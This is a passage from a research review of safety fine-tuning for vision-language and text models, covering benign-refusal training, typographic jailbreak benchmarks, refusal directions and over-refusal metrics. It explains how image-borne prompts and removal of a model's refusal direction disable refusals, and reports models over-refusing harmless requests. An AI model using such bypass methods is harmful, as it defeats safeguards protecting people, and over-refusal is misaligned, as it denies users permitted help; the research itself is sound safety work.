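The choice of phrases also matters. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that the phrase list in VLGuard's refusal detector includes "self-care", "positivity" and "harm reduction", which can occur in cautious but helpful answers. Counting those answers as refusals makes a model look safer on harmful prompts, and more restrictive on harmless ones, than it is. For some of its tests, the study instead gives a judge model the picture, the request and the whole reply, and asks whether the reply provides what the user wanted. This check would suit benign-refusal fine-tuning better because it does not depend on how the reply begins.

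### Both benchmarks use a recognisable format

MM-SafetyBench and FigStep both move the harmful content into the picture. In the MM-SafetyBench examples that Wang, Guan and colleagues show, a short phrase appears under a photograph, and the question refers to that phrase. In FigStep, the picture contains a typed heading and an empty numbered list. A model could score well by refusing any prompt with such a layout, whatever the words mean.

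The refusal examples contain medical scans, not typed lists, so the model cannot have copied this habit directly from them. But some of its replies suggest that the harmfulness of the words has little effect on whether it refuses. Both LLaVA-1.5 models refused when given a FigStep picture containing a request for signs of arthritis. The 7B version replied that it would not generate inaccurate information about a serious condition. FigStep includes medical questions among its forbidden topics, so the refusal counts as a success, although most people would want an answer. The obvious control is to put plainly harmless requests, such as a request for a holiday packing list, in the same layout. Without it, an attack success rate near zero could mean that the model recognises harm in pictures, that it refuses typed lists, or some of both.

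Harm in real conversations often has no special format. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) introduces a benchmark of everyday situations in which a picture and a question together involve a risk. Training several models on VLGuard and two other safety datasets produced only limited improvements. Only one of the datasets, SPA-VL, helped every model, and it raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by only about 1%. Many of the VLGuard-trained models' failures were stock refusals. The experiments did not include benign-refusal fine-tuning, but there is little reason to expect it to do better, because its refusal examples teach only a stock refusal.

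### No replication on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 was released in 2023, and Yi-VL-6B and LLaVA-NeXT in early 2024. Nobody seems to have published a replication of benign-refusal fine-tuning on a multimodal model released in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues lists recent work on safety fine-tuning, including VLGuard and several later datasets, but not this method.

The closest experiments on newer models use harmful prompts. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, researchers trained Qwen3-VL and other models to refuse harmful requests, mostly requests to locate something in a picture. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful questions about pictures, even a version of Qwen3-VL-8B whose training data had no refusals of ordinary questions. Refusals learned in one kind of task can therefore carry over to another in a current model, as the benign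 method requires. But the training and test requests in these experiments were both harmful, whereas the benign method trains on refusals of harmless prompts.

Results from old models can also be a poor guide to side effects. The same study cites an experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before answering. Fine-tuning it on VLGuard raised its refusals on MOSSBench, a set of harmless prompts that look sensitive, from 21.0% to 95.0%. The LLaVA models trained on VLGuard still answered more than three quarters of XSTest's safe prompts. The tests differ, and only MOSSBench uses pictures, but a refusal rate of 95% would make a model almost useless for such requests. Benign refusals might cause less trouble than VLGuard, as they did in the older models, or they might cause more.

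Newer models also have less to gain from this fine-tuning. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without any defence, FigStep attacks succeeded 32.4% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and 78.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by GPT-4o. If the older models' compliance bias came from a lack of refusals in their instruction data, developers who have since added safety examples may already have removed much of it.

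### Training on threatening pictures without refusals

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that uses no refusal targets. They collected abstracts of AI safety papers and had GPT-4o-mini turn them into descriptions of ominous scenes, with details such as warning signs and surveillance cameras. An image generator made 700 pictures from the descriptions. Each picture came with six neutral questions, such as what the scene shows or what the place is used for, and GPT-4o-mini wrote factual answers. They filtered out questions with words like "danger" or "threat". They trained four multimodal models on the 4,200 question-answer pairs, using LoRA and leaving the image encoder unchanged.

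Yang and colleagues reasoned that a model can take on a general character from what its training data imply. Research on text models had found that training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They hoped that training on pictures of threatening scenes would have the opposite effect and make a model more cautious.

The next table gives their results for the newest and oldest of the four models. AdaShield adds a warning to each prompt, without training. They use SPA-VL as a test in which the harm depends on how the picture and the question relate. The last column gives the share of harmless questions that the model refused in MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images.

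| Model | Defence | FigStep (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | SPA-VL (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 32.40 | 38.63 | 45.28 | – |
| | AdaShield | 2.40 | 8.57 | 32.45 | 24.82 |
| | VLGuard | 3.80 | 10.83 | 28.49 | 8.95 |
| | Threatening pictures | 5.60 | 14.29 | 22.64 | 2.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 78.40 | 62.26 | 65.47 | – |
| | AdaShield | 12.40 | 22.56 | 45.28 | 29.36 |
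| | VLGuard | 8.80 | 20.48 | 42.64 | 12.65 |
| | Threatening pictures | 14.20 | 24.64 | 32.45 | 1.82 |

On all four models, the threatening pictures and VLGuard were within 0.6 points of each other when averaged over the three attacks. VLGuard was better on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench every time, and the threatening pictures were better on SPA-VL. The threatening pictures also led to far fewer refusals of harmless questions.

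At least some of the protection that multimodal models get from fine-tuning does not seem to require refusals in the training data, which counts against the view that the refusal share is what matters. The threatening pictures were paired with normal answers to harmless questions and no refusals. One would usually expect training on such answers to leave a model's refusals unchanged or weaken them, but the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 38 points.

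It is less clear that the pictures' threatening content caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B twelve times, each time with 50 pictures in a different visual style. FigStep attack success fell from 35.6% to between 11.2% and 13.7%, and they concluded that the content of the pictures mattered and the style did not. But all twelve sets had threatening content, and they report no run with cheerful or neutral pictures. Training on thousands of descriptions might simply make a model more inclined to describe a picture than to follow instructions printed in it, and a judge would score that as a failed attack.

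One of their comparisons counts against this. When stronger models wrote the descriptions for the image generator, the pictures were less threatening, and FigStep attack success fell only to between 22% and 29%, compared with 12% for the same number of pictures designed by GPT-4o-mini. But the answers also differed between these runs, so a set of harmless pictures with similar questions and answers would still be the better test.

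Yang and colleagues also found that mixing in text-only safety data made the results 4 to 7 points worse than using the pictures alone. They think explicit refusals interfered with the caution learned from the pictures. The added examples had no images, so the result does not show that refusals attached to pictures would interfere similarly.

Nobody has directly compared the threatening pictures with benign refusals, and the numbers from the two studies can't be compared because their evaluations disagree. For LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard, Wang, Guan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.18% on MM-SafetyBench, while Yang and colleagues report 20.48%. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) describes this as a general problem in research on multimodal attacks and defences, where studies evaluate differently and often report only attack success. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models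 can gain some protection without refusal targets, but that refusal targets still help against typographic attacks, where VLGuard remained ahead on every model.

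## Did the model lose its ability to recognise harm, or only stop refusing?

Training a model to refuse harmless questions about chest scans cannot teach it which requests are harmful. Yet after this fine-tuning, models refuse typed requests for drugs and weapons and still answer most ordinary questions. Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the models could already tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, and that visual instruction tuning had only taught them to answer anything that came with a picture. Other researchers argue that the picture itself interferes with refusal by changing the internal activations that refusal depends on.

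In this debate, a model "recognises" harm if its internal activations, or its answers to direct questions, differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests. A model can recognise harm in this sense without that affecting whether it refuses.

### The argument from the refusal rate

Wang, Guan and colleagues ask what would happen if a model had learned nothing except how often to refuse. It would turn down about 28.57% of all prompts, the refusal share of its training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success on MM-SafetyBench would then fall to

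$$96.4\% \times (1 - 0.2857) \approx 69\%$$

By the same calculation, its accuracy would fall by about 16 points on VizWiz and 20 on ScienceQA, which matches the paper's estimate of 15 to 20 points. Accuracy actually changed by about one point, while attack success fell to 5.6%, so the model was refusing mostly attacks.

This rules out indiscriminate refusal, but the model could have identified the attacks by something other than harm. Both accuracy tests require a word, a phrase or a choice from a list, as does much of the ordinary data, whereas the attacks call for long lists of steps. A model that refused any prompt that looked unlike its ordinary data could produce similar results.

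The companion experiment makes that less likely. Its refused and answered questions were of the same kind, so the model could not simply learn to refuse unfamiliar material, yet most attacks still failed. The drop in ScienceQA accuracy was close to what indiscriminate refusal would cause, but VizWiz accuracy barely changed.

The model could also have recognised the layout of the attacks. XSTest offers a partial check, because its safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording and no pictures. After fine-tuning, Yi-VL-6B's refusals rose by 25.5 points on the unsafe prompts and 6 points on the safe ones, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's rose by 6.5 and 1.6 points. Layout cannot explain those differences, so for text prompts, at least, the extra refusals depend partly on whether the prompt is harmful.

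For pictures, the best evidence comes from other models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten multimodal models and found that nine of them refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful picture came with a harmless question. Pictures of typed harmful text led to refusals 10% to 60% of the time, apparently because the models could read the words. A fine-tuned model might therefore refuse typographic attacks because it reads the words and recognises the harm, but do much worse with a harmful scene that contains no writing.

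### The refusal direction

To say what changes inside a model when it stops refusing, researchers need a way to measure refusal there. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation or hidden state, and updates it at every layer. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They computed it as a difference of averages:

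$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $H$ is a set of 128 harmful instructions, $B$ is a set of 128 harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token. They computed a candidate for each combination of layer and token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts.

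Suppose activations have only two dimensions and average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). Adding it moves a typical harmless prompt to where harmful prompts usually lie. Removing it sets the first number of every activation to zero, so the two kinds of prompt no longer differ along that direction.

Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction does not always disable refusal completely. With the direction permanently removed, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test, but only 22.6% when the prompt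 included the model's default safety instructions.

Training on harmless prompts could make a model refuse harmful prompts but not harmless ones by shifting all of them equally along the refusal direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refuses any prompt beyond 0.8 along this direction, and that harmful prompts with pictures lie near 0.6 and harmless ones near 0.1. If fine-tuning moves every prompt up by 0.3, only the harmful ones cross the threshold. The training data need no information about harm if the two groups start far enough apart. But if pictures push the groups together, moving every prompt by the same amount cannot separate them. Nobody seems to have measured the direction before and after benign-refusal fine-tuning.

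### More than one direction

Later studies found that refusal involves several directions. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that having several directions provides little protection, because removing one still disabled refusal in all four models they examined. Six kinds of prompt attack also weakened the activation along this direction, by up to 83%. They call such models "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power goes out.

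One remedy trains a model to refuse in several independent ways. The procedure finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without it. It then looks for the new direction the model now relies on, blocks both, and repeats. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average after this training, and the models still complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts.

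Unlike Coalson and Hong's training on 5,000 harmful prompts, benign-refusal fine-tuning includes nothing that would force a model to find another way to refuse. If it mainly strengthens the existing refusal direction, attacks that suppress that direction should still work.

### How a picture changes the internal state

The main alternative to the compliance bias explanation is that adding a picture moves a prompt away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing harmless photographs with 1,110 malicious questions that made sense without them. Another language model judged LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies unsafe 1.91% of the time with no picture, 56.87% with a blank picture and 61.53% with the original photograph. Adding a picture therefore mattered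 much more than what the picture showed.

They then examined the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and can show them on a flat plot. Prompts with pictures formed a separate group from those without. To reverse the shift, they estimated it from a meaningless picture and corrected each activation:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{picture}} + \left(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{meaningless picture}}\right)$$

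One version of this correction cut LLaVA's unsafe replies to the original pairs from 61.53% to 3.15%.

The correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the picture is blank, the correction nearly restores the text-only activation, and refusals should return whatever caused their loss. The correction also removes useful information. In a later comparison in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), it lowered LLaVA's score on a general test of image understanding from 1,755 to 680.

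*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) compared how models respond to harmful pictures and to captions describing them. The researchers used 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, knives, alcohol and blood, and asked models to describe the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply for 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the pictures of them. The language model it was built from scored 86.4% on the captions, so visual training had hardly affected how it handled text.

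To find where refusals start, they converted the activation at each layer into probabilities for the next word and looked for the layer where words such as "sorry" first gained more probability than any others. Blocking attention to the harmful words in the layers around this point reduced refusals more than blocking it elsewhere. They then compared the average activations for each picture and its caption using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was low in the layers where refusals start. Adding the caption's average activation to the picture's restored some refusals, especially in those layers.

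However, adding the caption's activation also gives the model a description in words, so the extra refusals could come from information the model did not get from the picture, rather than from moving the picture's activation to the right place. The low scores for pictures also overstate the problem, since few people would want a model to refuse to describe a glass of beer.

### Losses without a picture

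Visual training can also weaken refusals of prompts without pictures, which a shift caused by pictures cannot explain. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) filtered unsafe material out of the data and then gave Llama-2-Chat 7B the usual visual training. Attack success on text-only tests, as judged by Llama Guard, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Zong and colleagues had earlier found that LLaVA-1.5 answered more unsafe text prompts than the language model it was built on.

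This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that models still refuse harmful text after visual training. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. Lee and colleagues found most of the increase in attack success on adversarial prompts, where it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On their other text test, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. Xu and colleagues used plain descriptive captions.

A loss of safety on text prompts fits compliance bias fairly well, since training on direct answers could make a model more willing to answer everything, but it also fits ordinary forgetting. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the visual training, the attack success rate fell to 3.1% for prompts with pictures but stayed at 44.8% for text prompts. So the two kinds of prompt do not seem to share a single tendency to answer that training can reduce for both.

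The effect of a picture also varies widely between models. In the 2026 comparison of ten models, five refused more than 90% of directly harmful questions whatever picture came with them. Adding a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals from 90.7% to 76.9%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, any picture, even a blank one, raised refusals from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. A picture always changes the activations, so that change alone cannot explain why a model complies, and how the developers trained the model must matter too.

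### Harm and refusal as separate signals in text models

Compliance bias requires that a model can represent harm separately from its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in text-only models by comparing activations at two tokens. Activations for harmful instructions were close together at the last token of the user's instruction, whether or not the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction, activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

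They also computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier token. To test it, they added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

This shows that the two directions have different effects, but it does not quite show that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgement of harm. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal. "No" could be one of those words, which may be why the model produced it.

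In a result more directly relevant to compliance bias, Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal signal of harm hardly changed. If this deliberate training leaves the signal in place, visual instruction tuning plausibly could too.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The model's harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16, and the harm signal distinguished harmful from harmless requests very clearly.

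Recognition can fail too, depending on the attack. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals inside Llama-3.1-8B as it processed three kinds of successful attack. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The harm signal returned, at least partly, while the model was writing its answer. Strengthening the tendency to refuse should therefore help most against attacks like the persona, and much less when the prompt doesn't produce a strong harm signal.

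### Is harm still readable when there is a picture?

For multimodal models, two groups reached opposite conclusions. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. These probes are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation to predict whether a prompt is safe. They were right about 90% of the time when a caption replaced the picture, but only about 65% with the picture itself. Probes trained on text-only prompts labelled about 70% of the unsafe prompts with pictures as safe. The researchers conclude that pictures make harmful requests look safer to the model.

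Wei and colleagues object that such tests often move the harmful part of the request into the picture, where a model may fail to understand it, because an abstract idea such as fraud is hard to draw. They instead left the harmful wording in the text and added a picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the activations formed three groups: harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and harmful prompts that it answered. Probes could distinguish the three almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

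They computed the direction from the refused group to the answered one. Moving refused prompts along this direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of them. Removing only the part of the shift along this direction cut attack success on one test from 84.9% to 12.4% without changing the model's score for general image understanding. A much smaller correction than the one Liu, Shang and colleagues used can therefore restore most refusals.

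These results probably differ because the harm was in different places. When the text contains harmful wording, a model can detect harm without understanding the picture, so the near-perfect probes provide little evidence about whether it recognises harm that only the picture shows. Consistent with this, removing the shift helped LLaVA-1.5-7B less when the harm was in the picture, with attack success falling only from 67.0% to 35.3%. On two other models, however, attack success fell below 10% even when the harm was in the picture.

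Another disagreement may come from how researchers plot activations. In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a blank picture to harmful prompts without changing the text, which raised the attack success rate against LLaVA from 15% to 34%. On a two-dimensional plot, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts then overlapped much more than before. But groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in the full activation space, so a probe would be a better test of whether they remain separate.

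Typographic attacks fall between these cases because the harm is in words shown in a picture. LLaVA can read printed text, so it is plausible that it still detects the harm in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, as Wang, Guan and colleagues believe, and that it detects harm less well in a scene without writing.

Models can also refuse while they still have the information needed to answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three multimodal models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain. The models then declined harmless questions they had answered before. Corrupting the picture still changed the internal scores of the words they were about to produce, so the picture continued to influence them. Suppressing the activity associated with refusal brought the answers back. If benign-refusal fine-tuning works similarly, a model that refuses to describe a photograph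 may still process it normally.

### What would separate the explanations

According to all the explanations, safety training on text leaves something useful in the language model, and a picture can stop it from having its usual effect. They also all predict that a blank picture can make an older model answer harmful questions, so more tests of that kind would do little to distinguish between them. The table shows where their predictions differ.

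| Measurement | Compliance bias | Pictures obscure harm | The model recognises the attack layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a blank picture, before visual instruction tuning | Still refused | Answered more often | No clear prediction |
| Probe for harm on picture prompts, before benign-refusal fine-tuning | Accurate | Inaccurate | Either |
| The same kind of probe, trained again after fine-tuning | About as accurate as before | More accurate, if fine-tuning repaired the problem | About as accurate as before |
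| Harmless words in the attack layout, after fine-tuning | Mostly answered | Mostly answered | Mostly refused |

The test in the top row would use a model that has finished only the captioning stage, before the language model's weights change. If the model refuses less often at that point, the cause must be the picture's effect on the activations. If refusals weaken only during visual instruction tuning, the answers in that training are the more likely cause. The researchers would have to read the replies carefully, because a half-trained model may just describe the picture.

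The other tests need matched prompts. Each request would appear as plain text, as words in a picture and, where possible, as a picture without words. Each harmful request would also have a harmless counterpart in the same layout. Researchers would run the model on the whole set before and after benign-refusal fine-tuning and record its replies and activations.

They would also need to score recognition separately from refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* judges each reply on whether it shows awareness of the specific danger and, separately, on whether it withholds help. A reply that refuses without showing that awareness counts as a "blind refusal". This scoring could miss recognition in models given benign-refusal fine-tuning, which trains them to refuse with a stock sentence even when they might have detected the harm.

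*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a better method to test whether a model recognises harm. In a benchmark of first-person videos, it asks the model in a separate prompt to describe what the user intends to do, who could be harmed, how, and with what result. The model earns up to five points for identifying the harm, regardless of how it responds to the original request. A fine-tuned model might refuse this question too, so researchers should ask it both before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers with the probe results.

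## Does it work for text-only models?

Nobody seems to have tested the full method of Wang, Guan and colleagues on a text-only model. Their multimodal models refused harmful text prompts somewhat more often after the training. In a related experiment, a text-only model trained without the ordinary data ended up refusing most or all harmless prompts as well.

### Text prompts without pictures

Wang, Guan and colleagues gave their models the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, with no picture attached. The table shows the percentage each model refused, as measured by string matching.

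| Model | Released model | Benign refusals | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.5 | 82.0 | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.5 | 90.5 | 97.0 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 41.5 | 67.0 | 93.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 58.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |

Training on benign refusals helped every model on unsafe text prompts, but the improvement was only about a quarter to a half as large as with VLGuard. On MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the picture, it was at least 94% as large. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 49 of the unsafe text prompts before training, 36 after training on benign refusals, and 7 after training on VLGuard.

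A difference of 13 prompts in a single run could be partly due to chance. When the researchers added benign refusals to the same model's full visual instruction tuning, it refused 77.0% of the unsafe prompts in one run, slightly above its starting rate, and 73.0% in the other, slightly below it. Still, all four models improved by at least six points after the short fine-tuning, so the effect is probably real.

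Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that changing the balance of refusals without adding safety knowledge is unlikely to help much with text-only prompts. They list this as a limitation of the method and leave it to future work.

Training on VLGuard worked well on text prompts even when every refusal was the same short, uninformative sentence, which supports the view that harmful training prompts make the difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 99.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts after this training, compared with 82.0% after training on benign refusals. The Mistral model refused 89.5%, compared with 65.5%. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B also refused many more safe prompts after the VLGuard training.

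This doesn't necessarily mean the models lacked knowledge. Every benign refusal came with a medical picture, while the few hundred text-only conversations in the ordinary data had normal answers, so the training, if anything, favoured answering when there was no picture. VLGuard's refusals also came with pictures, but its harmful wording can appear in a text prompt too, so a model could learn to respond to the wording. Training on benign refusals without pictures would help show whether the models lacked knowledge or had learned to refuse only when there was a picture.

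### A text-only model that refused everything

Wang, Hu and colleagues came closest to running that test, though for a different purpose. In their main experiments, training models to answer harmless prompts they tended to refuse also made them answer harmful ones. The researchers thought this happened because the models were trained to switch from refusing to answering, not because the prompts were oddly worded. To check, they kept the prompts and replaced the answers with refusals, expecting safety not to get worse.

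They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 of these prompts for a little over one pass. In one version, every target was the same refusal sentence. The other version used the released model's own refusals for 277 prompts and the fixed sentence for the remaining 723, which gave 154 different targets. They tested both models on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 200 harmless Alpaca instructions that were not in the training data.

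| Refusal targets | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Different replies to the 520 harmful prompts | Different replies to the 200 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1 | 3.0 | 105 | 200 |
| One fixed sentence | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 154 different refusals | 0 | 66.5 | 27 | 79 |

The model trained on one sentence replied to all 720 prompts with exactly that sentence. Its training loss had fallen to 0.019 by the end of the first pass. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual, the model gave each token of the sentence a probability of about 98%. It could reach such a low loss without using the prompt, and after that it had almost nothing left to learn.

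More varied refusals helped only partly. The second model replied to 121 of the 200 harmless prompts with the fixed sentence, which had been the target for most of its training examples. It was not refusing at random, because it answered 67 harmless prompts and no harmful ones, while random refusal at the same rate would have left about 174 harmful prompts answered. But the released model already refused nearly all the harmful prompts, so the different treatment of harmful and harmless prompts may be what remained of its earlier safety training.

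A safety benchmark cannot detect this kind of collapse because it contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Having a judge grade the replies does not help, since a refusal is the safest possible reply to every prompt in the test. Both fine-tuned models got the best possible mean harmfulness, 1.00. A better measure of whether a model refuses selectively is the difference between the fractions of harmful and harmless prompts that it refuses:

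$$S = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}$$

By this measure, the released model scores about 0.96, the model trained on varied refusals scores 0.34, and the model trained on one sentence scores zero. The attack success rate fell by one percentage point, while the model became almost useless.

The experiment also could not have shown that benign refusals repair a damaged model, because this model answered only 1% of the harmful prompts to begin with. The multimodal models, by contrast, had answered more than 90% of the image attacks.

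Several differences from the method of Wang, Guan and colleagues could explain the collapse:

- There were no ordinary data, so the refusal share was 100% instead of 28.57%.
- The prompts had been reworded to invite refusal. A released model would normally answer the medical questions.
- The replies ended exactly where the refusal sentence ended, so the training probably included the stop token, which Wang, Guan and colleagues left out.

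Wang, Hu and colleagues call the result unresolved. They could not tell whether the model stayed safe for the reason they had predicted or because it could no longer respond selectively. They write that a conclusive experiment would need either refusals as varied as the normal answers or ordinary data in the mixture, and would have to test the model on harmless prompts again. They also planned, but did not run, an experiment pairing refusals with harmless prompts that the model does not tend to refuse. Adding ordinary data to that experiment would have made it benign-refusal fine-tuning.

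Including ordinary data in training may not be enough to keep a text-only model's refusals from spreading to new harmless questions. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack that makes models unhelpful by adding refusals of harmless instructions to their training data. The models learned to write new refusals to harmless questions that they had not seen in training and that an unaffected model could answer. When the attack used template refusals, models trained on a larger share of them were less likely to give reasons for refusing. Benign-refusal fine-tuning uses similar data to protect models, so it works only if the refusals spread to harmful prompts much more than to harmless ones.

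### Adding refusals to a model that never had them

Researchers have added refusals to text-only models that had no safety training, preserved refusals while fine-tuning models for other tasks, and restored refusals that had weakened. But the training data that worked nearly always included harmful requests or refusals that describe such requests.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added refusals to the fine-tuning data of early open models, including Meta's first LLaMA. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase them as instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned the models with LoRA.

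Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by another model, began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and adding 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training data, reduced it substantially. Protecting LLaVA-1.5 with benign refusals took a much larger share.

With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, hardly changed, from 77.16% to 77.09%, so a standard test of ability can miss over-refusal just as a safety benchmark can. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data needed more examples like those in XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests look alike.

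They also found that models trained to refuse harmful questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained to refuse the instructions themselves. If training a model to refuse questions about burglary does not fully teach it to refuse to write a burglary guide, we should be cautious about expecting training on questions about chest scans to do so.

But a model may not need to see any harmful prompts to learn what to refuse. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained models on responses alone. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning with the prompt $x$ removed:

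$$L_{\text{response}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The researchers trained pretrained models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 ordinary responses and 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, without pairing any refusal with a request. The models still refused far more harmful prompts than models trained without the refusals. They refused almost as many as models trained with the prompts included, but needed more refusals in their training data to do so. The researchers considered the rate of false refusals acceptable.

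They also checked their scoring more carefully than most. They tested their judge, a larger Llama model, on 120 replies, and it classified 118 correctly. Half of the replies were difficult cases, such as a refusal followed by the harmful answer.

This is good evidence that a text model can use what it learned in pretraining to work out which requests to refuse. The refusals in the training data helped a lot, though, because they include what is being refused and why. For example, one is a refusal to give information about breaking into someone's house, which a model can connect to a request about burglary. Wang, Guan and colleagues used a refusal sentence that mentions no subject, so a model can't connect it to a particular kind of request.

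### Preserving and restoring refusals

A developer can preserve refusals by limiting what fine-tuning changes inside the model. Asif and Amiri's method, which does not rely on benign refusals, protects the internal structure that refusals depend on. It kept a model much safer than plain LoRA did during training on school mathematics. Wang, Hu and colleagues did train a safe model on harmless prompts with refusals, but it kept refusing harmful prompts only by refusing most or all other prompts too.

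Restoring refusals in text models is the closest parallel to what Wang, Guan and colleagues did with multimodal models, and it can take very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals with a single harmful prompt paired with a refusal. They first weakened the refusals of several chat models by training them on either 100 harmful examples or a harmless dataset for an ordinary task, such as summarising dialogues. They then trained each model on the single prompt and refusal for ten passes.

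They chose the example from 256 candidates with a procedure meant to make the repaired model respond to harmful prompts as the original model did, and to ordinary tasks as the fine-tuned model did. It was a general question about getting around security checks, with a short refusal. The table gives attack success rates according to a classifier that judges whether a reply is harmful.

| Model | Released | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired | After dialogue summaries | Repaired |
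|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as full recovery, but only the Llama model stopped answering harmful requests. Mistral and Qwen returned to answering them at slightly below their original rates, which were fairly high. A single example seems to bring back the refusals a model once had without adding many new ones. This may also help explain the XSTest results for LLaVA-NeXT, which uses a version of Mistral-7B. If the language model had only weak refusals, training on benign refusals had little to restore, while training on VLGuard could add new ones.

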